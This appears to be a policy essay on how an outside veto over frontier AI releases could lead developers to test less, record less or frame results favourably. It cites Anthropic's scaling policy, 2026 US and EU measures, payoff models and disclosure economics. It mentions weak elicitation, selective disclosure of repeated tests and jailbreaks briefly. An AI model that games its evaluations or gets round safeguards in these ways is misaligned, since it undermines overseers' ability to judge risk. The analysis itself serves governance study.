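# How an outside veto could change what AI developers test, record and report

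## What is an outside veto, and who can block an AI release today?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI models. Before releasing a model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The same company usually runs the tests, writes up the results and decides whether to release the model. Critics of this arrangement want an outside veto, meaning that a body outside the company could stop a model's training, internal use or release.

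The main argument for a veto is that a company with a lot of money at stake in a release is poorly placed to judge its own product. But the outside body would have to rely largely on the developer's evidence. If a bad test result can stop a release, the developer has a reason to look less hard for bad results, record fewer of them, or describe them more mildly. A veto meant to make decisions safer could then leave everyone, including the company, knowing less about the model. Whether that happens probably depends on who tests the model, who decides on its release, and who bears the burden of proof.

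### From training to release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does about them. The company adopted it voluntarily and rewrote it in February 2026 because it no longer wanted to bind itself to safeguards that competitors might skip.

The framework relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a framework or law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will treat another threshold, for AI research, as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles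 and automated research is a plausible cause.

Suppose the company has just trained a new model. Its staff give the model tasks that stand in for steps of a dangerous project, and score the answers. The scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails a task on the first try may succeed if testers let it reason step by step or take the best of many attempts. Anthropic admitted in an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques of this sort, though it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. An outsider who does not know how hard the testers tried can learn little from a low score.

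Outsiders also do some of the testing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a mid-2026 model, in the weeks before its launch.

Meanwhile, the company may already be using the model internally. This internal deployment, which can happen before or without public release, can range from helping engineers write code to running research unattended. Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already analyzed publicly. The promise covers risks from automated research and from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.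 Anthropic makes the determination itself, and the analysis can come out weeks after internal use began.

The findings go into a risk report, which describes the current level of risk but doesn't have to conclude that it is acceptable. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, not with each release, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Company experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

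A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An honest author can write a risk report about a dangerous model but can't complete a safety case for one. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic comes close to asking for safety cases. It writes that, at each threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that a particular kind of catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic wants third parties to decide whether these arguments are adequate, but it does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally.

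### Advice, binding review and veto

In an advisory review, such as Anthropic's external review, the company may overrule the outside reviewer's findings. Anthropic gives reviewers its risk report with almost nothing redacted and asks them to publish, within 30 days, any disagreements with it and ways to reduce the risk. They may also criticize the company's conduct in public. But they cannot block a model's release, and by default they receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it.

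In a binding review, the company must act on the findings, for example by repeating a test or adding a safeguard, but the reviewer can't block the model's release, as a reviewer with a veto could. In practice the difference can be small, since a reviewer who can require a safeguard that takes a year to build has something close to a veto for that year.

Any veto also needs a rule for cases in which the evidence is weak or missing. The rule can put the burden of proof on the reviewer, so that release goes ahead unless there is evidence of danger, or on the developer, so that release waits until the developer has shown that the model is safe enough. If nobody has tested whether a model can help an attacker shut down a power grid, the reviewer would have no evidence of that danger and could not block the release under the first rule. Under the second, the developer would have to address the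 gap before releasing the model.

A requirement of prior approval does not determine which rule applies, because the law may still oblige the regulator to approve every release unless it can identify a danger. Deadlines also matter, because if a company may release its model once 30 days have passed, the reviewer's silence counts as consent.

### Four feared responses

A developer facing a veto might run fewer or weaker tests, because the reviewer cannot refuse a release over results that don't exist. It might keep thinner records, with staff discussing a worrying result aloud but leaving it out of the minutes. It might also frame borderline results favorably, which is often possible because judging them can be subjective. Anthropic wrote in February 2026, for example, that ruling out one of its research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Or the developer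 might move decisions outside the review, for instance by settling the important questions before it begins, or by using a model internally when the veto covers only public release.

These reduce candor without requiring anyone to lie. Candor means telling a reviewer what one knows, including bad news the reviewer did not ask for.

The reviewer could solve part of this problem by producing its own evidence, as the outside testing of Fable 5 shows. But the developer holds the trained model, its earlier versions, the training data and the logs of internal use, and it employs the people who noticed when something odd happened. An outside tester can repeat a test that appears in a report, but would find it much harder to discover that staff ran another test and left it out. Anthropic promises its external reviewers the report and some time for follow-up questions, but not access to the model.

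### Who can stop a model in December 2026

| Arrangement | Status | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | The European Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| US export controls | Law, with a wider purpose than AI safety | The Commerce Department can cut off foreign nationals' access |
| US testing before release (order of June 2026) | Voluntary | None on paper |
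| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | None |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Bills in Congress | The government could block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary could block release |
| Anthropic's policy | Company policy | None for outside reviewers; the company's Trust must approve some risk reports |

The European Commission has the clearest legal power over AI releases. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines. It can demand documents and access to a model for testing. It can also request that the supplier restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever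 is higher. Suppliers don't need the Commission's permission to launch, so the burden is mostly on the Commission to justify intervening. The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

The United States has no comparable statute. Under an executive order of June 2026, the federal government may vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Developers take part voluntarily, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

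That same month the government stopped two models by other means. On June 12 it issued an export-control directive that suspended all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. The directive also covered internal use by Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called this the first known US use of export controls of its kind. By Anthropic's account, officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards, one that exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. In the same statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute sets out a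 fair and transparent process. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, as reported in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration approved. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to CNBC's July report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The administration finalized its testing framework in August and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers therefore face something that can work like a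 veto, with no public standard of proof or rule on who bears the burden.

Official concern had grown after Anthropic itself warned that Mythos was good at finding exploitable software flaws. O'Brien quoted David Sacks, a Trump adviser, complaining that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". The remark does not prove that the warning led to the directive, but other developers could easily conclude that volunteering bad news can lead to restrictions.

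The September 2026 accord is less strict. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Nothing in these commitments lets an auditor stop a release, so they provide only advisory review.

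Three proposals in Congress would create a veto in law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. How much of the burden this puts on the developer depends on what it must show to win approval. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent verification organizations to do the testing, so it matters who pays those organizations.

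The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, could also require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Government controls would therefore begin well before release. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

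A fourth text may come from talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, which Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relaying a Reuters report. Their bill would let the government block certain models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published the bill's text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

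Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its board. Since April 29, 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Trust to require an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The Board and the Trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. This is close to a veto, but the Board can change the policy after consulting the Trust. If the Trust doesn't request an external review, Anthropic has to hold one only when the public report omits information that readers would need to judge the risk and the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crossed the automated-research threshold.

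## Why would the power to block change what a developer tests and reports?

Under a veto, a developer may find that a safety test no longer pays. An example with invented numbers shows when this happens.

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and neither the developer nor the reviewer knows more than that. Release is worth 100 to the developer. Releasing a dangerous model costs the developer 30 in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, so it still gains 70. A test costs 2, catches 90% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. A safeguard costs 10 and removes the danger completely. The developer chooses the option with the highest average payoff.

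### Testing under advisory review

The developer's expected payoff from releasing the model untested is 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 94. Adding the safeguard to every model without testing would yield only 90.

If the developer tests, it has an 18% chance (0.2 × 0.9) of finding a danger. It then adds the safeguard, which lowers its payoff by 10, rather than lose 30. There is also a 2% chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it. The payoff is 100 − 2 − 0.18 × 10 − 0.02 × 30 = 95.6, so the developer tests. Because it can overrule the reviewer, it loses nothing by showing the result.

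The margin is only 1.6, and it depends on how much the developer would lose from a dangerous release. If that loss were less than about 21, testing would leave the developer worse off, and it would skip the test even under advisory review.

### A veto with the burden on the reviewer

If the reviewer now has a veto but also bears the burden of proof, the developer may still release an untested model. We assume for the moment that the reviewer sees every test result and that a refusal is final. If the developer tests, it has an 82% chance of permission to release, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × 100 − 0.02 × 30 − 2 = 79.4. The developer does not test, because its expected payoff without testing is still 94.

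This developer gains nothing from a good test result, because it could have released the model untested, and a bad result would block the release. Testing would leave it 12.6 worse off even if the test were free. The public is also worse off, because the chance that a dangerous model gets released is 20% under this veto, compared with 2% under advisory review.

A developer loses more by testing when it already suspects danger, which is when testing matters most. One that privately puts the chance of danger at 2% loses about 3 by testing, while one that puts it at 50% loses more than 33. Private knowledge causes a similar problem in sales law. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, a duty to disclose produces the best outcome when buyer and seller start out equally informed, but not when the seller knows more before investigating.

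### A veto with the burden on the developer

When the burden is on the developer, it earns nothing from an untested model. The strong test still yields 79.4, so the developer now has a reason to test. But it also has a reason to choose a weak test. If a test costs the same 2 but catches only 30% of dangerous models, the model passes 94% of the time and the payoff is 0.94 × 100 − 0.14 × 30 − 2 = 87.8, which is 8.4 more than the strong test yields.

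Each ten-percentage-point increase in the test's catch rate leaves the developer 0.4 better off under advisory review, but 1.4 worse off under a veto with final refusals. Under the veto, the developer therefore wants the weakest test that the reviewer will accept. That test may still look sound on paper, because the developer can weaken it just by putting less effort into elicitation.

The size of this effect depends on whether the reviewer can tell the strong test from the weak one. A pass on the strong test lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 2.4%, while a pass on the weak test lowers it only to about 15%. A reviewer that insisted on a chance of 5% or less after a pass would have to reject any test that catches fewer than 79% of dangerous models.

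Economists have found much the same pattern among sellers who choose their own tests. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, modeled a seller who picks a test in private and can hide a bad result by claiming that the test produced nothing usable. Among simple pass/fail tests, the seller picks one that is too easy to pass, and a regulator can make prices more informative by requiring a harder one. However, the same seller prefers accurate tests to noisy ones, and sellers who already have good news may choose a harder test to set themselves apart. Gill and Sgroi, in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-launch Reviewer*, describe the same trade-off, in which a product is more likely to pass a soft test but passing a tough one is more persuasive. An AI developer gains less from being persuasive if the reviewer only says yes or no, since a model that passes easily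 gets the same permission as one that barely passes.

The developer could also add the safeguard before testing. This yields 100 − 10 − 2 = 88, with no chance of a dangerous release. That payoff is much higher than the strong test's and slightly higher than the weak test's. A veto holder who accepts only strong tests could therefore push developers to make every model safe in advance. But this depends on a low-cost safeguard that works perfectly. If the safeguard cost more than 18.6, the developer would prefer to run the strong test first.

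### If a bad result means a delay

A refusal need not be final. Suppose that after a bad result the developer adds the safeguard, waits for the reviewer to check it and then releases the model. If the delay costs D, the strong test now yields 95.6 − 0.18 × D. With the burden on the reviewer, the developer gets 94 for not testing, so it does better by testing only if D is less than about 8.9. If the model would earn its 100 evenly over a year before a successor replaced it, a cost of 8.9 corresponds to roughly one month of delay.

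When the burden is on the developer, it can't skip the test, so the strong test remains the better choice even with larger delays. It beats the weak test as long as the delay lowers the developer's payoff by less than 20. The table shows the payoffs when the delay lowers it by 5.

| Arrangement | No test | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory review | 94 | 93.2 | 95.6 |
| Veto, burden on the reviewer, final refusal | 94 | 87.8 | 79.4 |
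| Veto, burden on the developer, final refusal | 0 | 87.8 | 79.4 |
| Veto, burden on the reviewer, fix and delay | 94 | 92.9 | 94.7 |
| Veto, burden on the developer, fix and delay | 0 | 92.9 | 94.7 |

What happens after a bad result therefore matters at least as much as whether the reviewer has a veto. If the reviewer reliably clears repaired models within a few weeks, the developer's incentives would be close to those under advisory review. But a developer that expects an open-ended delay may treat a bad result as a final refusal, even if it is not legally final.

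### What a reviewer can infer from silence

So far every bad result has reached the reviewer. But if the developer can test in private, fix what it finds and say nothing, it gets 95.6 again even under a veto. Can the reviewer work out what the developer is hiding?

A classic argument suggests that the power to block can often change what a developer reports. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The buyer always assumes the worst that fits the statement,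 so the seller does best to tell the whole truth.

Paul Milgrom reached the same conclusion in 1981, and economists call the process unraveling. The seller with the best product discloses its quality first to stand out, then the second best does, and so on until only the worst is silent. If the reviewer in the AI example knows that the developer ran the strong test but hears nothing about the result, the reviewer can conclude that the model failed, because the developer would have reported a pass.

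The argument works only if the buyer knows the seller has counted the apples. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if a silent seller might have no information, sellers with bad news can hide among those who never looked. DeMarzo and colleagues build on this result. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is an even chance that the developer ran the strong test. If the developer stays silent, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 20% to about 32%, far short of certainty. If the reviewer thinks only one developer in ten runs the test, it rises to 22%.

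If the reviewer bears the burden of proof, a suspicion of 32% probably isn't enough for it to block a release. If the developer bears the burden, the reviewer doesn't need to interpret silence, because the developer can't release without reporting a result. But the reviewer still has to consider whether the developer has other results it didn't report.

Real audiences also tend to be less suspicious than the theory requires. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research and lists the conditions for unraveling, including that disclosure costs nothing, that quality has a single dimension and that consumers draw rational conclusions from silence. AI risk has several dimensions, so a developer can report good results on biological weapons and stay quiet about hacking. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin, described in Public Citizen's *Study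 suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*, people with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and the recipients were not skeptical enough. An expert regulator would presumably do better than laboratory volunteers, but it would have less feedback, since it might never learn what a developer had withheld.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

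Requiring the developer to hand over every result, with penalties for hiding one, can end concealment by leading the developer not to test at all. In the example, private testing yields only 1.6 more than no testing, and the developer has something to hide 18% of the time. If the expected penalty for hiding a bad result exceeds about 8.9, the developer's best choice is not to test, because not testing yields 94 and open testing yields 79.4.

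According to Dranove and Jin, *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) and a later article by Steven Shavell showed that mandatory disclosure can lead sellers to collect less information. A drug company, for instance, might study side effects less if it had to publish everything it found. The evidence on whether drug and chemical companies actually behave this way comes later.

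Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model a firm that can pay to learn how much harm its product will cause. If the firm may withhold bad news, it investigates more often, and some of what it finds is good news that helps customers choose. If it must disclose everything, it investigates less often, but customers learn more from each investigation. Either rule can be better for society, depending on which effect is larger.

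A veto is harsher than the market in that model. When a firm discloses a moderate risk, it loses some customers, lowers its price and keeps selling. Knowing the risk helps it set the right price, so information keeps some value for the firm even when it must disclose everything. In the AI example with the burden on the reviewer, the information has negative value, and the developer would pay up to 12.6 to avoid learning the result of a free test.

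Disclosure duties can still be worthwhile. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell concluded that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers, partly because sellers who are allowed to keep quiet have too strong an incentive to gather information. Some of that information helps a seller get a better price without improving the product. A safety test that leads to a fix is more useful, so losing such tests is harmful even if developers would also drop some worthless ones.

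Polinsky and Shavell also point out that the problem would vanish if the government could perfectly regulate what firms investigate, because it could then require both the test and the disclosure. But regulators don't know enough to specify every useful test. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with abilities nobody has yet thought to test.

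Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, found that watching the testing as it happens can backfire on the reviewer. In their model, a sender pays to gather evidence and then decides whether to pay a third party to certify it. If the receiver can watch, the sender can credibly choose to learn nothing, and it does. If the receiver can't watch, the sender is tempted to look in secret for good news, and the receiver learns something when the sender finds some. The receiver therefore never gains from watching. The AI example works the same way when the burden is on the reviewer: the developer tests, and fixes what it finds, only if the reviewer isn't watching. The argument fails if untested models cannot be released, because choosing to learn nothing then means giving up the release.

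### How demanding the reviewer should be

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and an evaluator that decides whether to approve the product. The company gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. Everyone sees the results as they come in, so the company can't hide any and chooses only how long to continue its research.

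The estimated chance that the product is good moves up or down as evidence arrives. The company stops its research when the estimate is high enough for approval, or so low that further research isn't worth the cost. If the evaluator raises the level needed for approval, the company does more research on products that look promising and gives up sooner on doubtful ones. If the product looks good enough at the start, the evaluator approves it immediately and the company does no research, as happens in the AI example when the burden is on the reviewer.

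In this model, if a company gives up, its product never reaches the market. The extra mistakes are good products lost, which someone worried about catastrophes may accept. A strict standard becomes dangerous only if a company can release its product without meeting it, or can use the product in some way the evaluator doesn't control.

Because the evaluator doesn't pay for the research, it is always tempted to ask for a little more evidence. Henry and Ottaviani show that the evaluator does better by committing in advance to a standard somewhat more lenient than the one it would insist on case by case. The company then keeps researching doubtful products for longer, and both sides gain. Without such a commitment, as in the US government's interventions of summer 2026, a developer can't tell how much evidence will be enough, so expensive tests are a worse investment.

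In their most surprising result, a company can make only one take-it-or-leave-it request for approval, so the evaluator can't demand more research. This leads to too many bad approvals when research and delay cost nothing, and produces the highest total welfare when either is costly enough. But that total counts company profits equally with the evaluator's losses, a trade that a reviewer concerned with mass casualties would be unlikely to accept. The authors also discuss McClellan (2017), in which the evaluator gradually lowers the bar as bad results come in, so that the company doesn't abandon its research. A safety agency would probably struggle to defend lowering its bar for that reason in public.

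### Extra tests that the reviewer never sees

Selective disclosure, which means reporting some test results and withholding others, is a risk even when the law requires a strong test. In the example, the strong test misses one dangerous model in ten. If the misses are random, a developer that can quietly repeat the test has a better than even chance of getting a dangerous model to pass within seven tries. A reviewer who thinks the developer ran the test only once would estimate a 2.4% chance that the model is dangerous, when the chance is about 11.5%.

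Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, studied a less blatant version. A sender first runs a test in public, and everyone sees the result. It can then run more tests in private and disclose only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many private tests the sender could have run.

In the paper's main example, the receiver can respond with 0, 2 or 3, and the sender wants the highest number. Suppose the public test leaves an even chance that the state is good, so the receiver would respond with 2. The sender can then privately run a test that reveals the true state. It discloses a good result to get a 3 and withholds a bad one, hoping to keep the 2. But a receiver who expects this will treat silence as a bad sign and may no longer respond with 2, which also hurts senders who ran no private test.

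The problem arises when the receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run. If the receiver knows that the sender could run exactly five more, the sender can prove it is hiding nothing by running five and disclosing them all. But if the receiver has no idea whether the number is zero or 50, no amount of disclosure can prove that. A developer with its own computers can run many tests, so an AI reviewer is probably in the second situation. A reliable count of the tests run could therefore be very useful to an honest developer as well as to the reviewer.

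Dai and colleagues show that hidden tests need not damage a sender's credibility under a plain veto, where the receiver can only say yes or no. A sender whose public test has already earned a yes has nothing to gain from more good news. The damage comes when there are outcomes in between, such as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers only, because more good news could then lead to a full release.

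### What the example leaves out

The example treats the developer as a single decision-maker that cares only about its own payoff. Real companies employ safety researchers, some of whom joined to find dangers. They may run tests that don't benefit the company, object to weak tests or resign in protest. If their concern raised the company's perceived loss from a dangerous release above 50, the company would rather add the safeguard to every model than release one untested. This would make its models safer, but the company still would not run the strong test under a veto with final refusals and the burden on the reviewer, so the reviewer would get no more information.

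Reputation and repeated dealings could also change the answer. The weak test is worth 8.4 more than the strong one on a single release, but a developer that expects to return every few months might forgo that gain if discovery would bring much harsher reviews later. The reviewer has a reputation too. If it responds to the first honest bad result with a short delay rather than a ban, other developers will see less risk in testing. Henry and Ottaviani leave liability and reputation out of their main model, so their results don't show how strong these effects are.

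False alarms reduce the developer's payoff more under a veto than under advisory review. Suppose the strong test wrongly fails 5% of safe models. Under advisory review, the developer adds some unnecessary safeguards, and its payoff falls by 0.4. If the reviewer has a veto and refusals are final, the developer can't release some safe models, and its payoff falls by 4.

The largest omission is harm to other people. If a dangerous release costs the public 1,000, the expected public loss is 20 when the developer uses the strong test, 140 with the weak test and 200 with none. The developer's calculation includes none of this loss. Advisory review does well in the example only because the safeguard, at 10, costs the developer less than the 30 it would lose by releasing a dangerous model. If the safeguard cost 40, a developer free to overrule its reviewer would release the model even after a bad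 result, so it would have no reason to run the test. Advisory review would then leave the same 20% chance of a dangerous release as a veto with the burden on the reviewer. A veto with the burden on the developer would reduce that chance to 2%, provided the reviewer could recognize and reject a weak test.

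## How have AI developers behaved under thresholds they set for themselves?

No AI developer has worked under an outside veto for long enough to show how it changes testing and reporting. The closest direct evidence comes from Anthropic, whose own policy from September 2023 to February 2026 called for it to stop training or releasing a model that it could not make safe enough. A senior employee has since described how that rule affected the company's risk assessments.

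### The pause in Anthropic's old policy

Anthropic's old policy paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model was going to cross a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause until they were. It was the first company to publish such a framework. Eleven others have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, a research organization.

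The pause always had exceptions. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic could also amend the policy. Many outsiders still took the pause for a firm promise, partly because employees described it that way. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, recalling that Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

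In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the implied pause. It kept its existing safeguards. More demanding ones, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft by foreign governments, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic explains in the current version that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

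### Pressure to find that a model was safe

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would cross the company's next thresholds within two years, one for biological and similar weapons and one for automated AI research. According to Karnofsky, staff generally understood the policy to require protection against thieves backed by governments once they did. He saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company so much that the effect would be similar.

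The people assessing the models therefore knew that one particular finding could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that the safeguards would be strong enough. He does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls. When a critic treated his account as evidence of bad governance, he replied that he had meant psychological pressure, not demands from executives.

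This is pressure on conclusions, the third of the four feared responses to a veto. Karnofsky does not report that staff ran fewer tests, recorded less or moved decisions elsewhere.

Karnofsky had an interest in giving this account, because it supports the change he wanted. One commenter also complained that the debate ignored the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company went public, and Karnofsky's own stake through his marriage. But a company gains little from admitting that its risk assessors felt pushed toward reassuring answers, which is a reason to trust the account. Another employee, Drake Thomas, gave a similar though less detailed description. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Thomas wrote that the original approach had "distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics", meaning that it distorted what people believed as well as what they did.

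Karnofsky's account is good evidence that this pressure existed, but weak evidence of how much effect it had. The claim that it led to no unreasonable calls is harder to check, because people under such pressure may not notice that they are scrutinizing bad results more than good ones, and no outside reviewer repeated Anthropic's assessments.

His remedy was the risk report, because he thinks honesty is easier when a company has not imposed excessive penalties on itself for reaching certain conclusions. He wrote that under the old policy, anyone writing such a report would constantly have had to argue that models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards met the requirements.

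### A threshold that led to a repair

The same policy had worked differently at a lower threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards, designed for models that might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had not shown that its models were dangerous.

This put the burden of proof on the developer. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that after nine months and considerable effort, including a well-funded randomized trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A reviewer who had to prove danger would have had little basis for demanding the safeguards during that time. Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for situations where a developer can't show that a model is safe and nobody can show that it is dangerous, and he expects AI companies to spend a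 long time in it.

The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers (AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the model. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving forbidden help. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created a need for them. Installing them required work from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders helped secure that work.

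The policy also improved Anthropic's records in at least one way. To justify its decision to the board and the public, the company wrote a report on how its safeguards met the standard. Staff saw where the defenses were weakest when they gathered the evidence in one place. Later, when someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

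Karnofsky is unsure whether the stronger defenses were worth the effort, and Habryka doubts that they matter much. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka estimated that someone could jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of work, a small obstacle for a serious weapons project. He said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the question, and acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had taken many months to find a universal jailbreak, which works on any forbidden question.

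Karnofsky concludes that a threshold works best when it demands something ambitious but achievable. This fits the payoff model, in which a developer keeps testing if a bad result leads to a short delay, but stops if the delay is long and it is allowed to release an untested model. Anthropic could build the ASL-3 safeguards, so it could admit that it was unsure without serious consequences. It saw no practical way to meet the next level, where admitting doubt would have had much more serious consequences.

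### Did the remedy give up too much?

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They write that Anthropic would have fallen behind its competitors if it had kept the pause and obeyed it. If it had kept the pause but relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred a third option, in which Anthropic dropped the pause, explained why and published more about its risks. They particularly liked that risk reports cover models used only inside the company.

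Williams and Freund still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. Williams and Freund doubt that a report would have the same effect if it called the risk unacceptable and then justified the release. They also point out that Anthropic mostly reports on itself.

The LessWrong user aysja was much more critical, arguing that if the threat of a pause created pressure to misrepresent risk, people should doubt that Anthropic can govern itself. Aysja objected that Anthropic had instead removed the pause, which left it free to deploy very unsafe models. Aysja also argued that the pressure would remain, because the conflict between commercial success and safety will grow as models become more powerful. Karnofsky answered that people often feel pressure to avoid admitting mistakes,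 and that this is not a reason to condemn the institution they work in. He also rejected the assumption that a stricter commitment is always safer.

In a *TIME* article quoted by Mowshowitz, Chris Painter of METR worried that without a threshold that can halt development, danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. If they were right, the old rule distorted the company's assessments and offered little protection, so removing it was worthwhile. The same reasoning does not support removing a veto that a regulator would actually use, because that veto could stop some dangerous models even if it also distorted the evidence.

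### November 2026

On November 10, 2026, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. That conclusion would have been very awkward under the old policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not observed the required ability in its current models. In the system card (a safety document that accompanies a release) for its newest model, dated the day before, Anthropic put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.

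| Threshold | Consequence of crossing it | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
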